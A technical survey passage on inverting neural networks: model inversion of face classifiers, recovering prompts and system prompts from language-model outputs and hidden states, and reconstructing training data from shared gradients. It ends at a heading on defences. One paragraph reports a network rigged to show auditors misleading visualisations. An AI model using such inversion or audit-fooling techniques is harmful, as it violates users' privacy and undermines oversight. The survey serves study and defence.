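Researchers who study networks want pictures they can interpret, so they add priors. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties and produced clearer pictures than earlier versions of the method. This use of activation maximisation, called feature visualisation, has become a standard way to examine what parts of a network detect. The basic update rule has barely changed, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still adds a multiple of the neuron's gradient to the input. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network.

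Even a clear picture may reveal little about how the network handles real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small detector to a network to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during the search. A unit altered this way still responded to feathers in photographs, but during visualisation the detector switched it to a different signal, and the search produced a picture of a doughnut. When they altered the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A supplier could therefore deceive someone who audits its network with these pictures.

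Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. They fed finished visualisations back through it and compared its internal values with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualisations were about as similar to those photographs as a photograph of an unrelated class was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

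Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest generally doesn't let you predict its values elsewhere. For example, suppose that a unit's value rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1. It might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99, or jump to nearly 1 at 0.01. Both functions have the same maximum and minimum, but at an input of 0.5 one is near 0 and the other is near 1. They recommend using pictures made by activation maximisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

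The image that produces the highest output isn't always the most recognisable. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a network that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated searches kept producing face-like images, though the details varied from run to run. The most recognisable face didn't have the highest predicted response.

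### Model inversion recovers a typical member of a class

If each class is one person, a picture of the class can be a privacy leak. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, trained three kinds of face classifier on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Their attacker knows a person's name and wants to find out what they look like. The attack starts with a blank image of about 10,304 pixels and uses gradient descent to minimise 1 − f_name(x), where f_name(x) is the probability the classifier gives to that name for image x.

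To test the results, the researchers showed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a reconstruction and five photographs, and asked them to pick the matching person or say that none matched. For reconstructions from the simplest classifier, a single linear layer with a softmax, workers identified the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was present. The other two classifiers had hidden layers and gave blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The line-ups used photographs held back from training, so the test measured whether the attack had recovered a person's appearance, not a particular photograph.

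The gradients from the first section may explain why the linear classifier leaked most. Each training step changes its weights by multiples of the training photographs (∂L/∂A = exᵀ), and each step of the attack changes the image by multiples of those weights. Apart from traces of the initial weights, the reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of training photographs, with the target's own pictures added and other people's subtracted. A blend of seven pictures of one face is still recognisable. The pictures in a class such as "dog" show different animals, so blending them would not identify any one dog.

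Without the weights, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. Fredrikson and colleagues did this in about a minute per face for the linear classifier, but estimated 50 to 80 days for the others. Rounding the reported probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed face unrecognisable, because a small nudge usually doesn't change the rounded values. They didn't test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding. A learned inverse doesn't need these gradients, so the failure of this attack is weak evidence that rounded scores are safe.

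For deeper networks, attackers turned to generators. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced generative model inversion after earlier attempts on neural networks had, in the paper's judgement, failed to give convincing results. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form of its successors, which in the notation of the previous section is

minimise −log P(y | g(θ)) + λR(θ)

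Here y is the target person, g is a generator trained on public photographs to produce faces, and θ is the generator's input. The first term favours faces that the classifier labels y, and the second keeps θ in the range where the generator produces realistic faces. Some later attacks use a generator trained specifically for inversion, and recent papers report success rates above 90%.

Model inversion attacks still return representatives of a class, which may resemble training images without being any of them, as Haim, Vardi and colleagues note in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). A later section covers the other methods needed to recover actual training examples.

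### Separating what the attack recovered from what the prior supplied

Comparing the reconstructions with faces that the generator draws at random can show whether a detail came from the classifier. If 20% of the random faces have glasses and so do 20% of the reconstructions from different starting points, the attack has revealed nothing about glasses. If 95% of the reconstructions have them instead, the classifier associates glasses with this person, and a generator trained on different photographs should give the same result. A missing detail is weaker evidence, because the search can reach a high score without reproducing every distinguishing feature.

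The usual way of counting successes doesn't make this comparison. Researchers train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as successful if that classifier also labels it as the target. Ho and colleagues ran the second classifier on reconstructions that had failed a separate check of whether they showed the right person. In one set-up, it still labelled 89% of them as the target. In a control using photographs of unrelated people with randomly assigned target names, its label matched the assigned name for only 0.94%. In two other comparisons, the rates were 74% against 0.22%, and 98% against zero.

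The 89% is the share of known failures that the usual test would count as successes, not the overall failure rate. Ho and colleagues attribute most of the problem to patterns that fool both classifiers without resembling the person. Some of the gap may arise simply because a failed reconstruction can still share a few real features with its target, which a random stranger usually doesn't. Either way, a second classifier trained on the same data isn't an independent check.

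Ho and colleagues propose using a general-purpose model that handles both images and text to judge reconstructions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) scores the same reconstructions with both the usual classifier and a second one trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. If the two disagree, the reported success depends partly on which classifier is used. *DiffMI* (2025) asked ten people to say whether a reconstruction and a photograph showed the same person and, in a separate task, to pick the target out of a group of candidates. The second task is closer to how a stalker or a police officer would want to use the picture.

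### Forging a match and reading a message

An attacker who wants to pass a check can use any input that the check accepts. The login system from the first section stores f(password). If f were tanh(x₁ + x₂) and the real password were (0.5, 0.2), the stored value would be 0.604, and (0.35, 0.35) would also open the account.

Face recognition is more permissive because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same code, so the system has to accept any code that is close enough. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts a reconstruction from a face code as successful if a different face encoder gives it and the true face codes with a cosine similarity above a threshold, which is about 0.105 for one of the two encoders used. (Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.) The threshold is set where the encoder wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects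 the right person, so some strangers pass without any attack. Success by this measure means that the attacker can forge a match, but the picture may not look like the victim.

An input forged to pass a face check may not look like a face. Nguyen and colleagues warned that an attacker might present noise to a face or voice check, and that people nearby might not realise what was happening. The attacker still has to get the forged input into the system, which is easy if the system accepts uploaded files and harder if it takes its own photograph.

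To read a message, an attacker needs the original input, or at least the parts that matter. From tanh(x₁ + x₂), an attacker without a prior can learn only that x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.7.

When a function is injective, finding an input that matches a given output is the same problem as recovering the original input. A cipher with a fixed key must be injective, so anyone who knows the key and finds a preimage of the ciphertext has found the message. Other encodings can prevent recovery without preventing forgery. For example, a face encoder that gives many different pictures the same code may hide the enrolled photograph well but still let in a stranger who uses another picture with that code.

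A forged input is usually less useful to an attacker than the original. A stolen password opens every account where its owner reused it, while a substitute that produces the same f(password) works only on systems that use the same f. This limit is weaker for neural networks, because networks trained on the same data make some of the same mistakes. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool GoogLeNet, another image classifier, AlexNet gave 20.7% of them the same label, out of 1,000 possible labels.

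## Recovering text from a language model's outputs and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a vector of 768 numbers. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each embedding. But a gradient step almost always moves an embedding to a point that isn't any token's embedding.

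Rounding the result of gradient descent to the nearest tokens can give the wrong text, even when only one input could have produced the output. Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where both inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Only (3, 7) gives an output of 3.7. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at about (3.66, 0.37), where the output is also 3.7, but rounding gives (4, 0), whose output is 4.

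With two digits, the attacker could simply try all 100 inputs. A ten-token GPT-2 prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities.

### Relax, commit and check

The usual remedy is to replace the tokens with real numbers (a relaxation), run gradient descent on those numbers, convert the result back into tokens, and check the recovered tokens with a forward pass.

One relaxation is a softmax mixture. Each position i in the prompt gets a list of scores zᵢ, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

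sᵢ = softmax(zᵢ/τ),  vᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼEⱼ

Eⱼ is the embedding of token j. The temperature τ controls how sharp the mixture is, and a small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. When the program has to choose a single token, it picks the highest-scoring one.

A mixture can match the output exactly and still lead to the wrong token. If three tokens had the embeddings −1, 0 and 2, a weight of 2/3 on the first and 1/3 on the third would give 0, which is the embedding of the second. Picking the token with the largest weight would then give the first token instead of the second. Running the forward pass on the chosen token instead of the mixture reveals the mistake.

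In the other relaxation, a free embedding, the program adjusts vᵢ directly and then picks the token with the nearest embedding. This reduces the numbers to optimise at each position from 50,257 to 768, but vᵢ can drift far from any real token's embedding unless the attacker adds a penalty.

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested an earlier softmax method on Llama-7B, a model with seven billion weights. It recovered 0.4% of the tokens from the output of the fourth layer and none from deeper layers. They blamed vanishing gradients. By the chain rule,

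∂L/∂zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ/τ) (∂L/∂vᵢ)·(Eⱼ − vᵢ)

so a token that holds 1/50,257 of the weight gets almost no gradient. Small gradients needn't be fatal, though, since Adam compensates for them. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, made the softmax mixture work with a modified Adam, although on smaller models and much shorter prompts.

### From output probabilities back to the prompt

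Skapars and colleagues wanted to recover a whole prompt from the model's output alone. Their attacker has the weights, knows how many tokens the prompt has, and sees the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token. If x is the hidden prompt, x′ a candidate and y₁, y₂, … the output tokens, the search minimises

Φ(x′) = Σᵢ d(p(· | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁))

where p(· | …) is the list of next-token probabilities and d is a distance between two such lists. The main experiments use the probabilities for a single output token. The algorithm, SODA, searches all positions of the prompt at once:

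1. Set every score to zero, so that all tokens start with equal weight.
2. Run the mixture through the model and backpropagate Φ to the scores.
3. Take an Adam step, then shrink all the scores towards zero (by 10% for the smallest model).
4. Pick the highest-scoring token at each position and run these real tokens through the model. Stop if Φ is practically zero.
5. Clear Adam's running averages every 50 steps. Every 1,500 steps, also restart from small random scores.

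SODA also leaves out Adam's usual correction for running averages that start at zero, which makes the first steps after each reset larger. On random prompts of one to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly within 100,000 steps. It recovered 20.0% without the shrinking, 44.2% without the resets, and 45.5% with the usual correction. A plain search over free embeddings recovered 24.6%.

The table gives the percentage of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

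| Model | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million weights) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 small (85 million) | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The two GPT-2 models were about equally hard to invert, although one is almost 18 times the size of the other, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer. The Qwen models were harder to invert, perhaps because their vocabulary is three times as large, but five models are too few to separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the models' other differences.

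Natural text is easier to recover than random tokens. The TinyStories model was trained on children's stories, and SODA recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from such stories and 87.6% of those from Reddit comments, all one to ten tokens long. Skapars and colleagues also tried a text prior, which penalizes prompts to which the model assigns low probability. This prior raised the recovery rate for stories to 98.1% but lowered the rate for random prompts to 75.3%. With 100 different starting points, they recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens, but they don't report a success rate for that length.

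SODA fully recovered none of the 5,000 synthetic messages it was tested on, which were 15 to 24 tokens long and contained personal details. It put 139 of about 20,000 personal tokens in the right place, including nine from passwords. An attacker would need a large collection of outputs to benefit from that.

### When only the text is visible

A chat user normally sees the words of the reply and not the probabilities behind them. For this case, Skapars and colleagues use a different objective:

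Φ(x′) = Σᵢ [maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Each term is zero when the observed token yᵢ is the one the model rates most probable. This assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token, but deployed models usually pick tokens with some randomness. Even under that assumption, the recovery rate for random prompts was only 3.6% using the text of 25 output tokens, compared with 79.5% using the full probabilities for a single output token.

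A separate test used random prompts of at most three tokens and stopped after 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

| Visible for each output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Text and the top probability | 1.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| The top 5 probabilities | 19.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
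| The top 100 probabilities | 91.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 probabilities | 99.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

When SODA had only the text of a single output token, 98.2% of the prompts it accepted as matches produced that token but weren't the original input. This share fell to 15.0% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50 or more, but the recovery rate barely rose beyond 25 tokens. A long reply therefore seems to determine a short prompt, and the search fails because the text gives it too little guidance. A better search might succeed, so these low recovery rates don't prove that revealing only text is safe.

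As with images, a learned inverse depends on its training data. Skapars and colleagues trained one on pairs of prompts and 25-token replies. After training on children's stories, it recovered 29.4% of new story prompts, 9.9% of Reddit prompts and 0.2% of random prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one reply to a user's prompt from one who queries a service repeatedly to recover its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. All the replies the second attacker collects depend on the same system prompt.

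Skapars and colleagues suggest that a provider could use SODA to check an accusation that its model produced some harmful output. If the search finds a prompt that reproduces the recorded probabilities, that is strong evidence that the model produced the output. If the search fails, the provider's confidence that no such prompt exists should depend on how often SODA finds prompts that do exist and on how likely such a prompt was before the search. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues conclude that a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt exists, but this doesn't account for how likely one was before the search.

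### Why different prompts give different states

When SODA had the full probabilities, every match it found in these tests was correct. A mathematical result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain this. The result concerns the last hidden state, the vector that the final layer computes at the last position of the prompt. The model derives its next-token probabilities from this vector.

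They proved that, with probability one, no two different prompts give the same last hidden state. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chatbots, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Its activation functions are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. Tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't because of its corner at zero.
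- The developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

In the digit example, let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights are random and the inputs are digits. The inputs (3, 7) and (5, 5) give the same output only if 3w₁ + 7w₂ = 5w₁ + 5w₂, which requires w₁ = w₂. This condition is a line in the plane of possible weight pairs, and a random point has zero probability of falling on it. The same holds for every other pair of distinct inputs, and there are finitely many pairs, so with probability 1 no two inputs give the same output. The adding network from the first section, f = x₁ + x₂, gives (3, 7) and (5, 5) the same output because its weights are equal.

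For a transformer, the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same state. They then show that this probability remains zero after training by gradient descent.

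The theorem covers only inputs made of actual tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective on arbitrary real-valued inputs, so an input generated to approximate an output needn't resemble the original. In the digit example, (3.7, 0) also gives 3.7. Gradient descent on relaxed tokens can therefore find many wrong answers even when only one actual prompt fits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to output probabilities, the case that matters for SODA.

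The proof also treats weights and states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. If each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's state took 16 bits, there would be at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states. There are about 2¹²⁴⁹⁴ possible prompts of 800 tokens, so some would have to share a state (a collision). Almost all of these prompts would be gibberish, and collisions between ordinary texts seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting a collision was 0.000001.

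Finding the prompt can be hard even when the mapping is injective. Diffie and Hellman's candidate one-way function is injective too, and its security depends on how much computation the search takes. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. SODA recovered only 0.2% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 small, even with all the output probabilities.

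### Searching one position at a time

The problem becomes much easier when the attacker has the hidden state at every position. The state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so an attacker who has recovered the first t − 1 can try each vocabulary token in position t, run the model, and keep the one that reproduces the observed state.

Suppose the digit network reveals x₁ as well as x₁ + 0.1x₂. The attacker tries up to ten values for the first digit, fixes it, and then tries up to ten for the second. That takes at most 20 trials instead of 100. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the maximum falls from |V|ᵀ trials to T|V|. For 20 GPT-2 tokens, it falls from about 10⁹⁴ trials to about one million.

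SipIt, Nikolaou and colleagues' version of this search, uses gradients only to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 GPT-2 small prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random, SipIt recovered every token in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took about 3,890 seconds. A gradient method that searched for the whole prompt at once took about 6,130 seconds and recovered nothing.

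SipIt also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits. On average it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. In theory, recovery still works when the observed states contain noise, as long as the noise is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied what happens if the program leaves the choice of token until the end of each position's search. Their method uses the final-layer states of GPT-2 small:

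1. Start with an arbitrary embedding for the current position and keep the tokens already recovered fixed.
2. Adjust the embedding with Adam until the predicted state is close to the observed one or the steps run out.
3. Test the nearest real tokens in order of distance, with one forward pass each, and keep the first that reproduces the state. If none does, keep the nearest.
4. Add the token to the recovered text and move to the next position.

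On ten-token prompts from web pages, with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, the method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps helped too, since 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. Ten thousand candidates is a fifth of the vocabulary, so the most accurate setting relies partly on trying many tokens. With a setting that used much less computation, the method recovered 35% of the web prompts and 10% of prompts from Wikipedia.

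SipIt recovered all of the same 100 web prompts in 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate setting of the newer method recovered 96% in 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt tests a real token after every gradient step and can stop as soon as one fits.

The newer method made the most errors on common tokens such as "the", "of", "and" and the comma, because their embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens. Of its 542 errors, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, but most GPT-2 tokens in English text do, so that share alone means little. The method rarely got names, technical terms or digits wrong, and these are often the sensitive parts of a text.

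The attacker can also tell when the recovery has failed without having a copy of the original text. The recomputed state matches the observed one almost perfectly until the first wrong token, when the accumulated error jumps. By the end of the prompt, the error is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a successful recovery.

### Inference split between several parties

An attacker may get the hidden states at every position by taking part in the computation. A large model may not fit on one person's hardware, so in collaborative inference several people each run some of its layers and pass the resulting states to the next participant. Qu and colleagues consider a participant who runs their layers correctly but records the states they receive. The model is public, so this participant also has the weights of all the earlier layers.

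Their attack starts with a free embedding for every position at once. If F stands for the earlier layers and A for the recorded states, it minimises

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − Eₜ‖²

The second term is a prior that pulls each vᵢ towards the nearest real token. The attack then works through the prompt from left to right. At each position, it takes the ten tokens nearest to vᵢ and the ten that a separate language model ranks as most likely to come next, runs them through the earlier layers, and keeps the one whose state best matches A. The language model's predictions help with prepositions and punctuation, which Qu and colleagues also found hard to tell apart by their embeddings.

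In the main test, four participants shared Llama-65B, and the attacker had to invert 60 layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. Without the prior and the left-to-right matching, it recovered 38.5%. In one review, it recovered the flight number JP650 as "pp250" but got everything after the second sentence exactly right, so an early mistake doesn't always cause later ones. The attack recovered only about two-thirds of names and other key terms in full, since one wrong token makes the whole name wrong.

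Skapars and colleagues ran this attack on the output probabilities for a single token. It wasn't designed for that input, which lacks the separate state for each position that the attack uses to check tokens one by one. It recovered only 19.7% of random prompts of up to ten tokens, even though their model was about 2,000 times smaller than Llama-65B. The figures aren't directly comparable because the kinds of text differ.

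Keeping some of the weights secret did little to protect the prompt. Qu and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-65B that its owner had adapted with a small set of private weights. They estimated those weights and the prompt in turn, and still recovered 85.4% of the tokens.

Adding noise to the states was also a poor defence. When each participant added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the attack still recovered 79.5% of the tokens, while the quality of the model's own text dropped severely. The attack remained accurate when the states were rounded to eight bits, and rounding them to four bits made it considerably less accurate but badly damaged the generated text. Onoo and colleagues optimised softmax scores for whole texts and also recovered nearly all the tokens from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m under heavy noise, although their results for GPT-2 were much weaker.

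## Recovering training data from weights and from shared gradients

Training examples can leak through a network's finished weights or through weight gradients shared during training. In federated learning, several participants train one network by sharing gradients instead of pooling their data. A central server sends out the current weights. Each participant computes the weight gradient on its own examples, such as a hospital's scans, and returns only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, updates the weights and starts another round. Recovering the examples from these gradients is called gradient leakage.

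Most of the attacks below assume an honest-but-curious server, which runs the training correctly but analyses whatever it receives. With the weights fixed, the gradient is a function of the participant's example, so the server can try to invert it like any other output. A gradient has one number for every weight, which is usually far more numbers than the example has, so it can be easier to invert than the network's ordinary output.

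### Recovering an input by division

For one layer, the first section gave the weight gradient as ∂L/∂A = exᵀ, where x is the layer's input and e is the error that backpropagation carries back to the layer's output. If the layer also adds a bias b, the gradient for b is e itself. For unit i and input number j,

(∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) / (∂L/∂bᵢ) = eᵢxⱼ / eᵢ = xⱼ

as long as eᵢ isn't zero.

Suppose a single unit has weights (0.5, −1, 2) and bias 1, the private input is (2, 5, 1), and the target is 1. The unit outputs −1, so the derivative of the squared loss with respect to the output is 2(−1 − 1) = −4. The participant sends gradients of (−8, −20, −4) for the weights and −4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the input, (2, 5, 1). The server doesn't need the weights or the target for this, but because it has the weights, it can also compute the output and use the bias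 gradient to work out the target.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) credits the formula to 2018 work by Phong and colleagues. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended it to whole networks made of fully connected layers. Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one. In these classifiers, the division returns the features that enter the last layer, which the server still has to invert to get a picture.

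The gradient also reveals the label. In a classifier with a softmax and the usual cross-entropy loss, the error for each wrong class is the probability the network gave it, and the error for the right class is its probability minus 1. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the third class is right, the errors are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Only the right class has a negative error, so its row of the last layer's weight gradient points the opposite way from all the others. *iDLG* (2020) uses these rows to find the label before reconstructing the image.

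Participants usually average the gradient over a batch of examples, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient no longer recovers a single input. Suppose the batch also contains the input (0, 1, 4) with a target of 7. The network outputs 8, so the gradients are (0, 2, 8) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Averaged over both examples, they are (−4, −9, 2) and −1, and their ratio is (4, 9, −2). This is twice the first input minus the second, and the proportions depend on the errors of the two examples.

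A layer with many units gives a different mixture for each unit. With ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for an example also has zero error for it. If only one example in the batch activates a unit, that unit's ratio is exactly that example. With an honest server, such a unit arises only by chance, but a malicious server can choose weights that produce them. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that well-chosen weights allow exact recovery even from large batches. Participants who inspect the weights they receive may notice the manipulation.

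### Gradient matching

When division isn't enough, the server can search for an input that would have produced the observed gradient G. It makes up a dummy input x′ and minimises

D(x′) = ‖∂L(x′, y)/∂w − G‖²

1. Read the label y from the last layer, and fill x′ with random noise.
2. Run the network on x′ and backpropagate to get the weight gradient that x′ would produce.
3. Compute D, then backpropagate a second time, through the whole of step 2, to get ∂D/∂x′.
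4. Move x′ a small step against that derivative and return to step 2.

Step 3 takes the derivative of a derivative. This works best with smooth activation functions and is harder with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

An input can reproduce the observed gradient exactly and still not be the training example. Suppose the model is f = 3x, the target is 10, the loss is squared error, and the observed gradient for the weight is 16. That gradient is 2(3x − 10)x, which equals 16 at both x = 4 and x = −2/3. A prior that rules out negative inputs would leave only x = 4. A bias term would also distinguish the two inputs, because its gradient would be 4 at x = 4 and −24 at x = −2/3.

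Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reported in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that gradient matching recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token. Their image network had four convolutional layers, smooth activations and random, untrained weights, and their largest batch was eight images. NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, called it borderline in its meta-review and doubted that the attack would be plausible when participants batch their gradients.

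Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on more realistic networks. They replaced the squared distance with cosine distance, because gradients shrink as a network improves but their direction still depends on the example. They also added total variation as a prior. The table compares the peak signal-to-noise ratio of their method and the earlier one, in decibels, on 100 small photographs. An increase of ten decibels means the mean squared error is a tenth as large.

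| Network | Squared distance | Cosine distance with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| The same network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet20, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet20, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The earlier method worked almost perfectly on the untrained network it was designed for and poorly everywhere else. Results from that network alone would have exaggerated how widely the attack worked, while the ResNet results alone would have suggested that gradients were safe.

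Geiping and colleagues also recovered recognisable photographs from single-image gradients of a trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier. They recovered two pictures of a fish clearly, but almost nothing usable of a black swan. The trained weights in effect acted as a prior, so some details shifted towards what is typical of the class. An owl's eyes, for example, came out too large.

Averaging the gradient over 100 images made most of the reconstructions unrecognisable, but the object was still easy to identify in the best five. Averaging protects some images in a batch much better than others. Taking many training steps before sharing the update barely helped. After 100 small steps on one image, the reconstruction was almost as good as after one (19.4 decibels against 19.8).

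### Separating the examples in a batch

Does an averaged gradient determine the examples behind it, or does the attack need a prior to choose among many possible batches? Wang and colleagues proved that the gradient alone can be enough. Their network computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), and the gradient for aⱼ is, up to a constant,

gⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢσ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the batch and rᵢ is the error on example i. The server gives every aⱼ the same value and draws each wⱼ at random. In a wide network the errors hardly depend on any single wⱼ, so the numbers g₁, g₂, … are samples of one function at many random points. From these samples the server can estimate the function's average third derivative. For a smooth activation such as tanh, this is a weighted sum of the terms xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ ⊗ xᵢ, three-way tables that contain every product of three of an example's coordinates.

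If the examples are linearly independent, this sum splits into its terms in only one way, and each term gives one example. With a linear activation, the third derivative is zero, and the gradient reveals only a mixture of the batch, as in the division example.

The efficient algorithm is guaranteed to work for batches of up to about d^(1/4) examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that is roughly seven examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of units must grow in proportion to d. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used batches of two artificial inputs and 5,000 units. The proof also assumes that the server chooses weights to suit the attack, so it doesn't cover a server that sends out an ordinary trained network. Wang and colleagues point out that, for arbitrary weights, inverting a gradient is NP-complete even for a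 single example, so no known efficient method works in every case. They suspect that when attacks fail, the gradient usually contains enough information to recover the inputs, but the search gets stuck.

For text, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) narrows down the tokens without first separating the batch. Each transformer layer multiplies the hidden state zₜ of every token by a weight matrix. The gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix is Σₜ zₜeₜᵀ, where eₜ is the gradient with respect to the product for token t, so each column is a weighted sum of the tokens' hidden states. If a batch has two tokens and each state has three numbers, the columns normally span the plane that contains both states. The state of a wrong token will almost certainly lie outside that plane, so the token can be ruled out. The same test works in higher dimensions as long as the batch has fewer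 tokens than each state has numbers.

An earlier attack, DAGER, tests each candidate token and keeps it if its state lies in this subspace. If the gradient contains a little noise, the true states no longer lie exactly in the subspace, so the test rejects them. TIGER instead uses the distance to the subspace as a loss. It adjusts a free embedding to reduce this distance, summed over the first 15 layers, then picks the nearest real token. In decoder models it recovers one position at a time, as SipIt does. In encoder models every state depends on the whole text, so TIGER has to search all positions together. The server must know the number of texts and their lengths.

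The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B, a decoder model from Google, on texts of 16 tokens. The score measures the overlap between recovered and true tokens, ignoring their order; 100 is perfect. The noise is the standard deviation of the random number added to each entry of the gradient.

| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise 0.00001 | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
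| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero at every noise level in the table. It also scored zero when the gradients had only 16-bit precision. The same precision lowered TIGER's score for four texts from 99.1 to 94.5.

On an encoder model with 300 million weights, TIGER's score fell from 90.8 for one text to 60.3 for sixteen. At the lowest noise level, its score for sixteen texts was 22.3, slightly below the 22.9 of LAMP, an older attack. Without noise, LAMP's score rose from 9.8 for one text to 23.3 for sixteen, although larger batches should be harder. Common words probably match by chance more often in a large batch, so scores around 20 may not mean that the attacker can read anything. TIGER also has trouble recovering the order of longer texts, scoring 64.5 on a single text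 of 256 tokens when order didn't matter and 26.5 when it did.

### Defending a shared gradient

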